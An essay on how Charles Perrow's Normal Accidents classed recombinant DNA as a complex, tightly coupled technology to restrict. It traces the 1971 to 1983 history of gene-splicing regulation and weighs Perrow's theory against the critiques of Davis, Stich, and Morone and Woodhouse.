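# Recombinant DNA as a high-risk technology in Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents

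## Gene splicing rules and the theory of normal accidents, 1971 to 1983

In *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999), the American sociologist Charles Perrow placed recombinant DNA among the technologies that will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He concluded that society should restrict it but not abandon it. The case is unusual because Perrow built his theory from accidents in reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and ships, then applied it to a technology that had not had any.

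Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, a technique called gene splicing, and putting the result into a host cell that copies it. By the time Perrow's book appeared, biologists had argued about the safety of this work for more than a decade. They had stopped some of it, restarted it under strict rules, and then relaxed most of the rules.

### How gene splicing works

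To splice genes, a biologist first cuts DNA with a restriction enzyme, a protein that bacteria use to defend against foreign DNA and that cuts the chain only at particular points. The most important of these enzymes was EcoRI, which Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports was isolated in 1972 from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) by a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's San Francisco laboratory. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, then found that EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends. Each has a short run of unpaired bases that will pair with any other end cut by the same enzyme, whatever species the DNA came from.

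The biologist next joins the cut fragments to a vector, a carrier that a cell will copy, by mixing the two so that their matching ends stick together. A common vector is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. The ring closes with the new piece inside it, and the biologist puts it into a host, often *E. coli*. The host copies the ring every time it divides, so a single altered cell grows into a colony that carries the foreign gene. If the host can also read the gene, it makes the protein. Perrow's example was human growth hormone, which bacteria had already produced.

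Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford worked out the plasmid method in 1973. Earlier attempts had used a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* points out that a phage could bring in unwanted genes of its own. Plasmids were simpler and worked for many more kinds of DNA, which is largely why worry about one experiment spread to the whole field.

### From one experiment to federal rules

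Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells, and chose the monkey virus SV40 as the carrier. He also planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters and makes human cells in culture look like tumor cells. Janet Mertz, who worked with Berg, described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on June 28, 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg from there to object. Pollack did not want anyone growing a tumor virus inside a bacterium that grows in people, and later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition." Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* work that autumn.

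Neither Pollack nor anyone else could cite a case of human harm. In January 1973 about 100 scientists reviewed the known viruses at the Conference on Biohazards in Biological Research and, by Fredrickson's account, found no evidence that any of them caused cancer in people. SV40 had contaminated some polio vaccine in the 1950s, and the data available to them on several million recipients suggested no change in cancer rates.

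In June 1973, Boyer described the EcoRI work at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a summer research meeting. It was now clear that biologists could use sticky ends to join DNA from almost any two organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the matter. In their letter, they warned of new hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature."

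In July 1974 the committee, chaired by Berg, called on scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. The first was making plasmids that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains lacked. The second was joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, to draw up guidelines, and it proposed an international meeting.

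About 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. The experiments they feared were the same ones that could show whether the fear was justified, a difficulty that never fully went away. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, pushed for a partial solution, which was to design hosts and vectors that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning a large majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards, and four or five people voted against the final statement. The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day.

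The central idea was to require more physical and biological containment for experiments with higher estimated risk. The National Academies' *Safety Regulations* describes physical containment as laboratory procedures and equipment that kept organisms in, and biological containment as the use of strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One working group at Asilomar gave its highest hazard class to "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist cuts up an organism's whole DNA and copies the fragments without knowing what each one does. Mammalian DNA caused the most concern because it seemed more likely to contain something that could infect humans. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the dispute, thought the group had assigned the containment levels arbitrarily, though it is hard to see how it could have done otherwise when nobody had measured the risks.

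The NIH turned the scheme into formal guidelines in 1976. They applied only to federally funded laboratories, though companies complied voluntarily. For mammalian DNA, they required an "EK2" host, a strain of *E. coli* weakened so that fewer than one cell in 100 million should survive under natural conditions.

### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

The 1976 guidelines barely changed for more than two years. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters attributes much of the delay to an oversight in the guidelines, which contained no clear procedure for revision, so any proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. The first substantial relaxation came at the end of 1978, and a rapid one followed in the early 1980s. Walters judged that by about 1982 the NIH committee had essentially finished the task that Asilomar had foreseen for it. Most experiments by then needed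 only the lowest level of containment.

Part of the justification was experience. The chemist John Abelson wrote in *Science*, as Time's *Doomsday* reported, that five years of work with recombinant DNA had produced no reported case of infection, and the following years added none. A few years without a reported infection are strong evidence against frequent accidents, but very little evidence against an accident that happens once in a century.

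Biologists had also learned more about K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most of them used. In tests in England, people swallowed far more K-12 than they plausibly would in a laboratory accident, and the bacteria disappeared from their stools within a few days. A 1977 conference at Falmouth concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 being turned into a dangerous gut pathogen. Some evidence also suggested that some supposedly novel combinations of DNA arise in nature. These findings carry more weight than the clean record because they help explain it. They are also narrower, since they concern one weakened host inside a laboratory, and the National Academies still treated the deliberate release of engineered microbes as an open question.

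Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard Medical School, had made this case most fully in a January 1977 lecture, which The Harvard Crimson printed in condensed form. Davis complained that people in the public debate ignored natural selection when they assumed that any new organism might survive and spread. Strains of *E. coli* compete fiercely in the gut to grow faster, get scraps of food and attach to the gut lining, and most new strains lose within days. K-12 had been adapting to laboratory dishes for at least 30 years, so it would compete poorly in the gut, and a block of foreign DNA would normally slow its growth further.

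Davis then distinguished three events that had been conflated in the debate: making a harmful organism, infecting a laboratory worker, and starting an epidemic. On the first, he argued that evolution had already tested the combination of bacterial and mammalian DNA. Gut bacteria live among DNA from dying human cells, and if short stretches of mammalian DNA had helped them, biologists would find such stretches in *E. coli*, but they do not. For infection, Davis assumed the worst case, a strain that made botulinum toxin. A serious infection would still require four unlikely conditions to hold together. A worker would have to swallow the bacteria, K-12 would have to survive, its foreign DNA would have to not prevent that survival, and the crippling of the EK2 strain would have to fail. As for epidemics, 25 years of work on highly infectious agents at the Army's Camp Detrick had caused 423 laboratory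 infections and no recorded spread to anyone outside. Davis was confident enough to offer publicly to drink recombinant DNA.

The argument is strong, but it depends on multiplying small probabilities, and multiplying them this way is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, which they might not. A plasmid can pass from one bacterium to another. If it reached a vigorous gut strain before its first host died, the weakness of K-12 and the added weakness of EK2 would stop mattering at the same time. Davis recognized this, calling the chance of such a transfer the important question and saying it needed extensive investigation. EK2 strains also transferred plasmids poorly, which made a transfer less likely but still possible.

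*Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) describes other arguments from the critics, which did not depend on K-12 becoming a successful germ. Some held that any gene could do harm, even one that was harmless in a harmless donor, because a gene's effects depend on its neighboring genes and the rest of the cell. Others feared that bacteria carrying the gene for an animal protein might provoke the immune system into attacking both those bacteria and the body's ordinary *E. coli*. Critics also disputed how freely bacteria and higher organisms exchange genes in nature, on which Davis's appeal to evolution relied. These arguments did not show that an accident was likely. The critics claimed that biologists did not understand the interactions well enough to say, which is close to where Perrow's theory begins.

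### The theory Perrow built from Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, pumps that helped cool a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. According to Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a course review of Perrow's book, all four failures occurred within thirteen seconds, while coolant drained through the valve for 140 minutes. Misled by their instruments, the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water, and over half the core melted.

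A presidential commission put most of the blame for the Three Mile Island accident on the operators. Perrow replied in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that they had to decide what to do about the cooling water before anyone could know which decision was wrong. They could have handled any one of the failures, but not the combination. Perrow argued that such combinations are bound to occur in systems of a certain type, and the article already listed recombinant DNA among them. The article did not yet distinguish "highly interactive" from "tightly coupled", which *Normal Accidents* later treated as two separate properties.

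Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or poorly understood ways. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow lists the features that mark it:

- parts with different jobs sit close together;
- several parts depend on one shared component (a "common-mode" connection);
- subsystems interconnect;
- substitutes are scarce;
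- processes feed back on themselves;
- controls are numerous and affect one another;
- operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings;
- nobody fully understands the process.

One of Perrow's ship accidents shows how dangerous proximity can be, though it sounds the most harmless of these. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a wreck in the Mississippi and tore its hull exactly where an oil tank met the pump room. Although the ship's design did not connect the tank to the engine, oil seeped into the pump room, then along a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

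Tight coupling is a lack of slack, delay or substitutes, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Its marks are these:

- the process cannot wait;
- its steps come in a fixed order;
- only one method reaches the goal;
- supplies, equipment and staff have little to spare;
- the only buffers, backups and substitutes are those the designers provided in advance.

A normal accident, which Perrow also calls a system accident, needs several failures that interact in ways nobody anticipated. Complexity makes these interactions hard to foresee, and tight coupling leaves no time to recover from them. By "normal" Perrow means built into the system, not frequent; he notes that dying is normal too, though each of us does it only once. Component failure accidents are far more common. In these, parts fail in an expected sequence, and people could in principle have prevented the accident. According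 to the Ohio University review, Perrow roughly estimated that American nuclear plants reported about 3,000 events a year, that a tenth of these were accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them small.

Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. When part of it fails, everyone can see what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect one another in unexpected ways, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow put DNA in the same corner. The axes have no units, so each system's position reflects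 Perrow's judgment.

Perrow thought that adding safety devices often made matters worse, because a backup is one more part that can fail and one more connection through which a failure can travel. On one of the Ranger moon probes, a short circuit in a testing device installed for safety drained the power supply before the craft arrived. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a safety committee insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet; one tore loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. (Perrow classed Fermi as a component failure accident, but the trouble still started in a safety device.) E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, concluded that common-mode failures come from the complexity that engineers add to designs, often to prevent such failures. An official study had calculated that core melts were virtually impossible. Calculations like that one and Davis's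 are only as reliable as the list of interactions used to make them.

Perrow also argues that better management cannot solve the problem, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organization. Tight coupling requires central control, since there is no time to deliberate and only those at the top can see the whole system. But when a complex system fails in an odd way, only the people next to the failure have much chance of working out what it is, so complexity requires local control. A dam can run on central control and a university on local control, but a nuclear plant needs both at once, and Perrow could find no way to provide both short of a massive and inefficient redesign. An example came after Three Mile Island, when Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's builder, told operators at every plant with the same equipment to keep the emergency water running. Some months later operators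 at another plant followed this instruction, with dangerous results, and the rule was then revised to be closer to what the Three Mile Island crew had done.

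## The argument of the 1984 chapter

The chapter "Exotics: Space, Weapons, and DNA" starts with the American space program, where people fought openly over central and local control. Perrow describes three ranks: the designers, the ground controllers who watched the sensors, and the astronaut, who had almost nothing to do on the first Mercury flights. Following Tom Wolfe's *The Right Stuff*, he explains that astronauts gained a larger role because the public had made heroes of them. Keeping them alive and bringing them home added much of the complexity that could cause emergencies. Mysterious failures then sharpened the dispute between the crew and ground control.

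The weapons case concerns false alarms. On November 9, 1979, test data simulating an attack got into the live system. Screens in Colorado, the Pentagon and Honolulu showed a massive Soviet attack, and the military put a thousand Minuteman missiles on low-level alert. In June 1980, a defective 46-cent chip raised a false alarm twice, three days apart. The device containing the chip constantly sent a routine message to check that the lines to the command posts were open. This message had the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles, and the chip changed the zero to a two. Staff at NORAD, the air defense command, had no monitor showing what the device actually sent, much like the operators watching the valve light at Three Mile Island. They knew the alarm was false because neither satellites nor radar had picked up a launch. Gene splicing has no similarly quick way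 to check whether an altered bacterium has left a laboratory.

### Eco-system accidents

Perrow's argument about recombinant DNA depends on the idea of an eco-system accident, which he introduced earlier in the book while discussing dams. In such an accident, a human system turns out to be linked to a natural one that people had thought separate. After engineers dammed the Colorado River in 1935, the area around the new Lake Mead, which had previously had no earthquakes, had about 6,000 minor ones in ten years. Near Denver, the Army started pumping contaminated water from nerve gas production down a well two miles deep, and the first earthquake came six weeks later. People suspected the well within a year, but the Army denied that it could be responsible and kept pumping. The tremors continued until about two years after the pumping stopped.

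Perrow did not number the steps of the argument about gene splicing, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Biologists can now make organisms that have never existed in nature.
2. Such an organism, once outside the laboratory, may interact with other living things in ways nobody anticipated.
3. Because it is new, nobody knows much about how it will behave there, and investigators may struggle to trace any harm back to it.
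4. Nobody can be sure of stopping it before the harm spreads.
5. The victims would mostly be bystanders, fetuses and future generations, possibly in very large numbers.

Perrow excluded two of the best-known pollution cases of the time from this category. At Love Canal, in New York State, toxic waste leached out of a chemical dump. At Seveso, in Italy, a reactor explosion spread dioxin over a town. Perrow classed both as component failure accidents because the companies already knew about the danger. His classification depends on whether anyone knew of the link, regardless of how severe the environmental damage is. Hooker Chemical knew what it had buried at Love Canal. By Perrow's account, plant officials at Seveso had instructions to pay their neighbors readily for dead farm animals, and the safety device protected the plant by blowing the poison up a stack, which contaminated the town.

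Berg's committee had published a list of the gene-splicing experiments it feared most. If bacteria carrying tumor-virus genes infected a worker through a torn glove, the accident would resemble Seveso, since both would involve a known hazard and a failed barrier. The distinctive part of Perrow's argument therefore concerns harms that nobody had listed. Evidence for or against such harms is also the hardest to get.

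Perrow worried about them because knowledge of a man-made material in its new surroundings is "extremely limited by its very novelty." A company that spills a familiar poison can look up its effects, but there is no record of how a new organism lives in soil or in the human gut. If people fall ill, doctors may not connect the illness with a laboratory, particularly if the organism has moved or passed its genes to another organism. Perrow expected unintended interventions in nature to become more frequent as scientists learned to reproduce more natural processes.

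The argument from novelty is stronger for some experiments than for others, though Perrow groups them all under the single label "DNA." A weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* with one well-understood gene added is mostly a familiar organism. A "shotgun" experiment, which uses unknown DNA fragments, fits Perrow's description much better.

Perrow also used a different kind of evidence in this chapter than in the rest of the book. He had accident reports for reactors and ships, but for gene splicing he relied on scientists' fears of accidents, which he drew from three histories of the controversy, by Nicholas Wade, by John Lear, and by Sheldon Krimsky and David Ozonoff. He followed these histories from Pollack's telephone call through to the Asilomar conference, and credited Pollack as perhaps the first scientist to recognize the danger of a hybrid with unknown infectivity. Kelman noted in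 *Beyond Body Counts*, a 1984 review of the book, that Perrow admitted to being on "shakier ground" here because less was known.

Perrow also rejects the absence of reported infections as a measure of the risk. On page 322, he uses DNA research to illustrate how experts redefine a problem to suit their methods. Someone trained to count, he argues, will count the experiments done without an accident, whereas Perrow prefers to ask about potential consequences. His objection is fair if the clean record is considered alone, but it is weaker against the tests in which people swallowed K-12, because those tests examined one of the steps an accident would require.

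### The laboratory and the released organism

Perrow's chart, which he reprinted in *Accidents, Normal*, puts DNA among the complex, tightly coupled systems, along with nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions and military early warning. It is easy to accept that DNA is complex, at least for organisms that can exchange genes with their neighbors, but the tight coupling is harder to judge because it is unclear which system he was rating.

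If Perrow was rating the laboratory, his rating of tight coupling looks wrong. Biologists around the world deferred the two kinds of experiment named by Berg's committee for about seven months, and nothing broke down as a result. A biologist can freeze a culture and come back to it later, or destroy it. When phages proved awkward as carriers, Boyer and Cohen used plasmids. Perrow counts room for delay and alternative methods as signs of loose coupling. The same chart puts universities and research and development firms, where biologists were splicing genes, in the complex but loosely coupled corner. Perrow in effect put the same people in two corners, depending on whether he was looking at their organization or their material.

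A released organism fits Perrow's idea of tight coupling better. It multiplies at its own pace, and people cannot pause its growth. At the start of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow describes tightly coupled processes as ones that people cannot turn off and whose failed parts they cannot isolate. Both descriptions suit an organism that has established itself outdoors. In *Normal Risk*, Gephart reads the theory as holding that organizations cannot prevent or mitigate ecological disasters once the technological system is operating. For gene splicing, this is far more plausible after a release than before one.

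Even so, recombinant DNA does not fit the idea of tight coupling perfectly. According to Ohio University's review, a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly compared with human thinking. An infection that spread over several weeks would give officials much more time to think than the operators had at Three Mile Island. There are also buffers that nobody designed, such as the competition in the gut that Davis described. People still might be unable to reverse a release even if they understood it, which is a serious problem but somewhat different from having no time.

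*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* raises the more general difficulty that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, so the two axes are not really separate. A released microbe, for example, is hard to stop because it multiplies and can pass on its genes, and its effects are hard to predict for the same reasons.

If the tight coupling begins only when an organism leaves the laboratory, then using a host that cannot live outside it makes the whole system more loosely coupled, because an escape no longer starts anything that people need to stop. Perrow recommended this general kind of redesign for dangerous systems. He also thought many production processes, such as air traffic control, had started out complex and tightly coupled and become less so with experience. Kelman asked whether continued experience would make the interactions in genetic engineering less unexpected,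 and admitted having no answer. The question was important because a positive answer would mean that DNA's place on the chart was temporary.

### Safeguards that fail together

The philosopher Stephen Stich had set out a calculation much like Davis's in *The Recombinant DNA Debate* (1978). He listed four events that must all happen before an altered bacterium causes a serious epidemic: biologists must make a pathogen, and it must escape, be able to live in nature, and compete successfully with organisms shaped by natural selection. Stich took the probability of an epidemic to be the product of the four probabilities. Experiments could measure the chances of escape and of survival in nature, so he thought that multiplying these two would give an upper limit on the risk.

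The multiplication again assumes that the events are independent. If escape and survival each have a probability of 1 in 100, multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000. But one way out of a laboratory is inside a worker's gut, and a strain hardy enough to live there may also be hardier elsewhere. In the extreme case, the strains that escape are the same ones that survive, and the probability of both events is still 1 in 100. The only upper limit that holds in every case is the smaller of the two probabilities. Using the chance of survival given that the strain has escaped would repair Stich's method, but that chance is harder for biologists to measure.

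The error grows with the number of safeguards. Perrow gave no figures for this, so the ones that follow are invented for illustration. Five independent safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100 will all fail together with probability

(1/100)^5 = 1 in 10 billion.

Now suppose that a single cause, occurring 1 time in 100, accounts for every failure of three of the five. The plasmid transfer that Davis wanted investigated could be such a cause. The three safeguards now work as one, and the probability that all five fail is

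(1/100)^3 = 1 in a million,

which is 10,000 times higher. The shared cause does not even have to be common. If the three safeguards fail separately as before, but something also defeats all three at once 1 time in 10,000, the answer is still about 1 in 100 million, a hundred times worse than the figure for full independence.

Several thousand experiments without an accident would be unsurprising at any of these rates, so a clean record of that length would not show which rate was correct. Over a million experiments the difference would matter a great deal, because a risk of 1 in a million per experiment would produce one failure on average. This arithmetic does not show that real containment had such a shared weakness.

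### Why Perrow restricted DNA and abandoned nuclear power

In the final chapter, Perrow sorted technologies into three policy classes by placing them on a second chart. One axis was catastrophic potential, his rough estimate of how many people outside the system an accident could harm. It took in component failure accidents as well as system accidents. The other was the cost of alternatives, meaning how expensive it would be to get the same benefits some other way. Ohio University's review gives the classes and their members:

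| Policy | Position on the two axes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat less potential for catastrophe, or costlier alternatives | DNA research, some marine transport |
| Tolerate and improve | Low catastrophic potential, costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highways |

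Perrow left operators out of the count of victims. He counted an accident to passengers as a catastrophe if it killed more than 100. The ranking depended mostly on third-party victims, who are bystanders, and fourth-party victims, who are fetuses and future generations. For these groups he judged nuclear power, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA the worst, with possible accidents that "could be very, very large indeed," while accidents involving chemical plants and ships would normally harm hundreds. He was less sure about DNA in another passage, where he wrote that nuclear power, nuclear weapons "and, arguably, recombinant DNA" had catastrophic potential for these victims.

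Perrow deliberately ranked technologies by their worst accidents, although average yearly deaths were also available for many of them. He drew on surveys in which experts and members of the public rated thirty activities. The two groups agreed about which activities were dreaded, catastrophic or poorly understood, but disagreed about which were riskiest overall. The experts' answers seemed to follow the death statistics, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and harm to future generations. Perrow thought the public had recognized a real difference between a disaster that destroys a community and the same number of deaths scattered across a country.

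If recombinant DNA belonged in the worst group for potential victims, the cost of alternatives must explain much of why Perrow treated it more mildly than nuclear power. He thought society could replace nuclear power with solar power or safer coal plants. Gene splicing promised benefits that were harder to get by other means, and his "restrict" class included technologies whose benefits were great enough to justify some risk.

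That reasoning does not apply equally to every use of gene splicing. Early in the book, Perrow objects to the claim that we must release organisms that eat oil spills, since safer ships and better control of the industry could nearly eliminate the spills. On his own two axes, this use falls close to the "abandon" class. There is a much stronger case for tolerating the production of a human protein inside a closed vessel, because the organism need never leave and the alternative may be scarce or expensive. The chart's single point for "DNA" does not show this difference, and rules for particular uses would have fit the theory better than one verdict on the whole technology.

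### The race with Japan

Companies objected to restriction, arguing that they were competing with Japan to sell the products of genetic engineering and could win only if looser safety standards let them work faster. According to a 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, Perrow replied that the public would get the same benefits whether it bought the products from American or Japanese firms. He accepted that American companies would lose money, and that the wider economy might too, but argued that the lower risk of a catastrophic accident would more than make up for it.

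The first half of Perrow's reply is sound, because the nationality of the firm that makes a drug matters little to a patient who needs it. But Perrow assumes that Japanese firms would go ahead, and if they did so under looser rules, some of the danger would move to Japan. An organism capable of causing a worldwide epidemic would not stay there. American restrictions would still reduce the number of risky experiments if other firms did not fully replace American ones, or if other countries copied the rules. If neither happened, Perrow would have answered the argument about lost profits but only partly answered the one about safety.

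The Columbia reviewer admired the book but called its discussion of economic consequences "vague and superficial." The example was nuclear power, where Perrow conceded that abandonment would cause serious economic dislocation but replied that this "might be better than a nuclear accident" that contaminated a populated area. He may be right, but the comparison needs estimates of how bad the dislocation would be and how likely the accident is. Perrow called his own balancing "impressionistic," but cost is one of the two axes that decide the policy, so the estimates are still needed. For DNA, someone would have to estimate what patients lose when safety rules delay a treatment, and the claim that the public gets the same benefits from Japan leaves out any such delay.

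### Stich's objection to banning what might go wrong

If Perrow had called for a ban because a catastrophe was possible, Stich's earlier objection to what he called the "doomsday scenario" argument would have applied. The argument starts from a premise that no informed person would deny, that even a low-risk experiment *could* produce a killer strain. To justify a ban, it also needs the principle that people should stop doing anything that could possibly lead to such a catastrophe. Stich objected that this principle would rule out almost all scientific research. A chemist's next compound could turn out to be an uncontainable carcinogen, and an experiment in artificial pollination could produce a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest.

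Stich added that a ban could lead to catastrophe too. If the climate changed, people might need to alter crops quickly to prevent a famine, and they would not know how. He compared the argument for a ban to Pascal's wager, which holds that we should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. The wager gives no guidance once we consider a jealous rival god who punishes Christians. Perrow himself mentions a more ordinary example of the same problem. Researchers were working on microbes that could replace chemical processes requiring high temperatures and pressures, so holding back gene splicing might mean keeping some of the dangerous chemical plants he describes elsewhere in the book.

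Perrow argued that the way some systems are built makes accidents inevitable, not merely possible. He did not propose a ban. He was willing to tolerate mines and chemical plants that can kill people, and he considered what society would lose by giving up a technology. However, his theory does not provide an accident rate. "Inevitable" could mean once in ten years or once in ten thousand. For a technology with no accidents to study, calling an accident inevitable without saying how often to expect one is little different from calling it possible. To that extent, Stich's objection still has some force.

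Perrow is closer to a more cautious principle that Stich took seriously, which is that we should not allow an activity to continue unless we know with considerable assurance that the probability of disaster is very low. Stich objected that this principle ignores benefits. Perrow's second axis partly answers this objection, since it counts the loss of large benefits against stopping an activity, and restricting an activity is milder than stopping it.

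A less famous part of Stich's paper poses a bigger problem for Perrow's argument. Many people think that we have a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to do good, and Perrow's concern for bystanders and future generations has much the same appeal. Stich accepted this kind of principle in many cases but argued that it does not clearly apply to recombinant DNA. To harm people is to leave them worse off than they would have been in the normal course of events, and it is unclear what the normal course is. If it includes the research, a ban harms the patients whom the research would have saved. If it does not, the ban merely fails to help those patients, and the research harms anyone who dies in an accident. Future generations could include both victims of an escaped organism and patients helped by the research. Perrow's chart names them as victims but counts them as patients only within the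 cost of alternatives.

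## How the assessment has held up since 1984

Morone and Woodhouse (1986), two political scientists, studied the regulation of recombinant DNA and were much less worried than Perrow. In *Averting Catastrophe*, they asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. They examined toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They had expected to find that regulators had done poorly, but they found "a surprisingly intelligent process," and recombinant DNA was their clearest example.

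### Start cautious, test, relax

Regulators first limited the damage a mistake could do. The original NIH guidelines required containment and banned six classes of experiment, including the deliberate release of engineered organisms, the use of DNA from certain pathogens, and any culture larger than ten liters. Scientists then tested the risks instead of waiting for an accident, and the NIH relaxed the rules as the results came in. By spring 1982, it no longer banned any class of experiment outright.

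Besides the tests in which volunteers swallowed K-12, one study followed 64 people who worked with the strain for two years, using only standard laboratory precautions, and never found it in their stools. The NIH also paid for a "worst-case" experiment, in which researchers tried to make a dangerous organism by putting DNA from a virus into *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, at a much lower rate than the virus itself would have. This reassured most scientists, but critics noted that the one infection had taken a route that did not exist before gene splicing. Both were right, since the danger was new but smaller than that of handling the virus.

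Morone and Woodhouse contrasted gene splicing with nuclear power. In 1975 a study directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT put the chance of the worst plausible reactor accident at one in a billion per reactor per year. Nobody could check that figure by experiment, and experts were still arguing about it ten years later. In gene splicing, scientists could contain the worst accident and test the estimates of risk. If Morone and Woodhouse were right, Perrow was wrong to put both technologies in the same corner of his chart, at least for work inside laboratories.

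Their strategy works best on hazards somebody has thought to test, whereas Perrow worried most about hazards nobody had listed. But biological containment offers some protection against those too. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), the engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson use the example of lifeboats, which a ship can carry without anyone predicting every way it might sink. Similarly, a host that dies outside the laboratory limits the harm from genes whose effects nobody foresaw, provided it dies before passing them on.

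Some critics attributed the scientists' agreement to self-interest. They argued that biologists spoke freely about the risks until outsiders threatened to regulate the research, and then united to defend it. The NIH also both funded and policed the work. Morone and Woodhouse replied that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role, yet experts still argued openly about reactors. They accepted that self-interest probably mattered but did not think it fully explained the consensus. They also conceded that the good safety record across their five cases was partly due to luck, and that some harms might not have appeared yet.

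### What Perrow said later

Perrow maintained the warning in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), where he listed genetic engineering, a broader category than recombinant DNA, among possible "recent entries" to the risky systems, along with global financial markets and space-based missile defenses. He expected new threats from it. He also suggested policies for such systems, including making their operators pay for accidents, running them on a smaller scale, moving them away from cities, and shutting some down. But he gave no example of an accident or near miss in genetic engineering, and he left DNA in the same place on the chart. He was more willing to revise his views about computers. After the date change in 2000 caused only isolated failures, he wrote that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

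In an afterword to the 1999 edition, Perrow reviewed several disasters that had happened since 1984: the *Challenger* explosion, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He judged that none was truly a system accident, because in every case people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

Perrow also tried to explain why Bhopal was the only disaster of its kind, although hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of one for decades. He argued that a catastrophe requires many conditions to coincide: a large release, wind that carries the gas toward people living nearby, houses that let it in, no warning, and no effective emergency response. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal, but the other conditions were absent. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded in 1974 on a Saturday,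 when few workers were there.

Seventeen escapes of this kind are not very reassuring. If each release independently had a 16 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 17 without one:

(1 − 0.16)^17 ≈ 0.05.

The same reasoning could apply to gene splicing. For a disaster, all four events on Stich's list would have to happen, and the organism would also have to spread faster than the medical response could contain it. A laboratory could come close many times without anyone outside noticing. But Perrow supported his argument about chemicals with 17 known releases, and he had no comparable list for recombinant DNA. The comparison is also less comforting because an organism that survives outdoors can keep multiplying until it meets the other conditions for a disaster, whereas a gas cloud causes one only if those conditions are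 present before it disperses.

### Why there has been no known disaster

The absence of a known recombinant DNA disaster has three main possible explanations. The hazard may have been small all along, the precautions may have worked, or the conditions for a catastrophe may never have coincided. All three could be partly true, and the explanation may vary between experiments.

After the NIH relaxed its rules, gene splicing became routine in laboratories around the world, mostly at low levels of containment. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, some should then have become visible. The lack of such harm is the best evidence that the hazard was small. Together with the tests on K-12, it makes a strong case that ordinary gene splicing in weakened hosts was never very dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about work with dangerous pathogens, for which regulators kept tighter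 rules.

Records of one barrier failing and another stopping the organism would help show that precautions worked. Records of harmful organisms that escaped but died out for reasons nobody had planned would help show that the conditions merely failed to coincide. Laboratories would have to report failures that hurt no one, and also how much work they did, because ten escapes in a thousand experiments is a much higher rate than ten in a million.

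### The record of laboratory accidents

Two incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) became public in 2014. In one, staff thought they had killed anthrax bacteria and moved the samples to laboratories with less protection. The treatment was inadequate, and dozens of workers may have been exposed, though none fell ill. In the other, a CDC laboratory contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu virus with the far more dangerous H5N1 and sent it to the Department of Agriculture, where chickens given the sample died. The staff who learned of the mistake took about six weeks to tell the CDC's leaders.

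These were component failure accidents in Perrow's sense, and both involved pathogens already known in nature. They are evidence that good laboratories make simple mistakes, but not that engineered organisms behave in surprising ways. A similar failure had already occurred in Beijing in 2004, when researchers caught SARS after working with virus that had apparently not been fully inactivated. The outbreak reached nine people, and one researcher's mother died.

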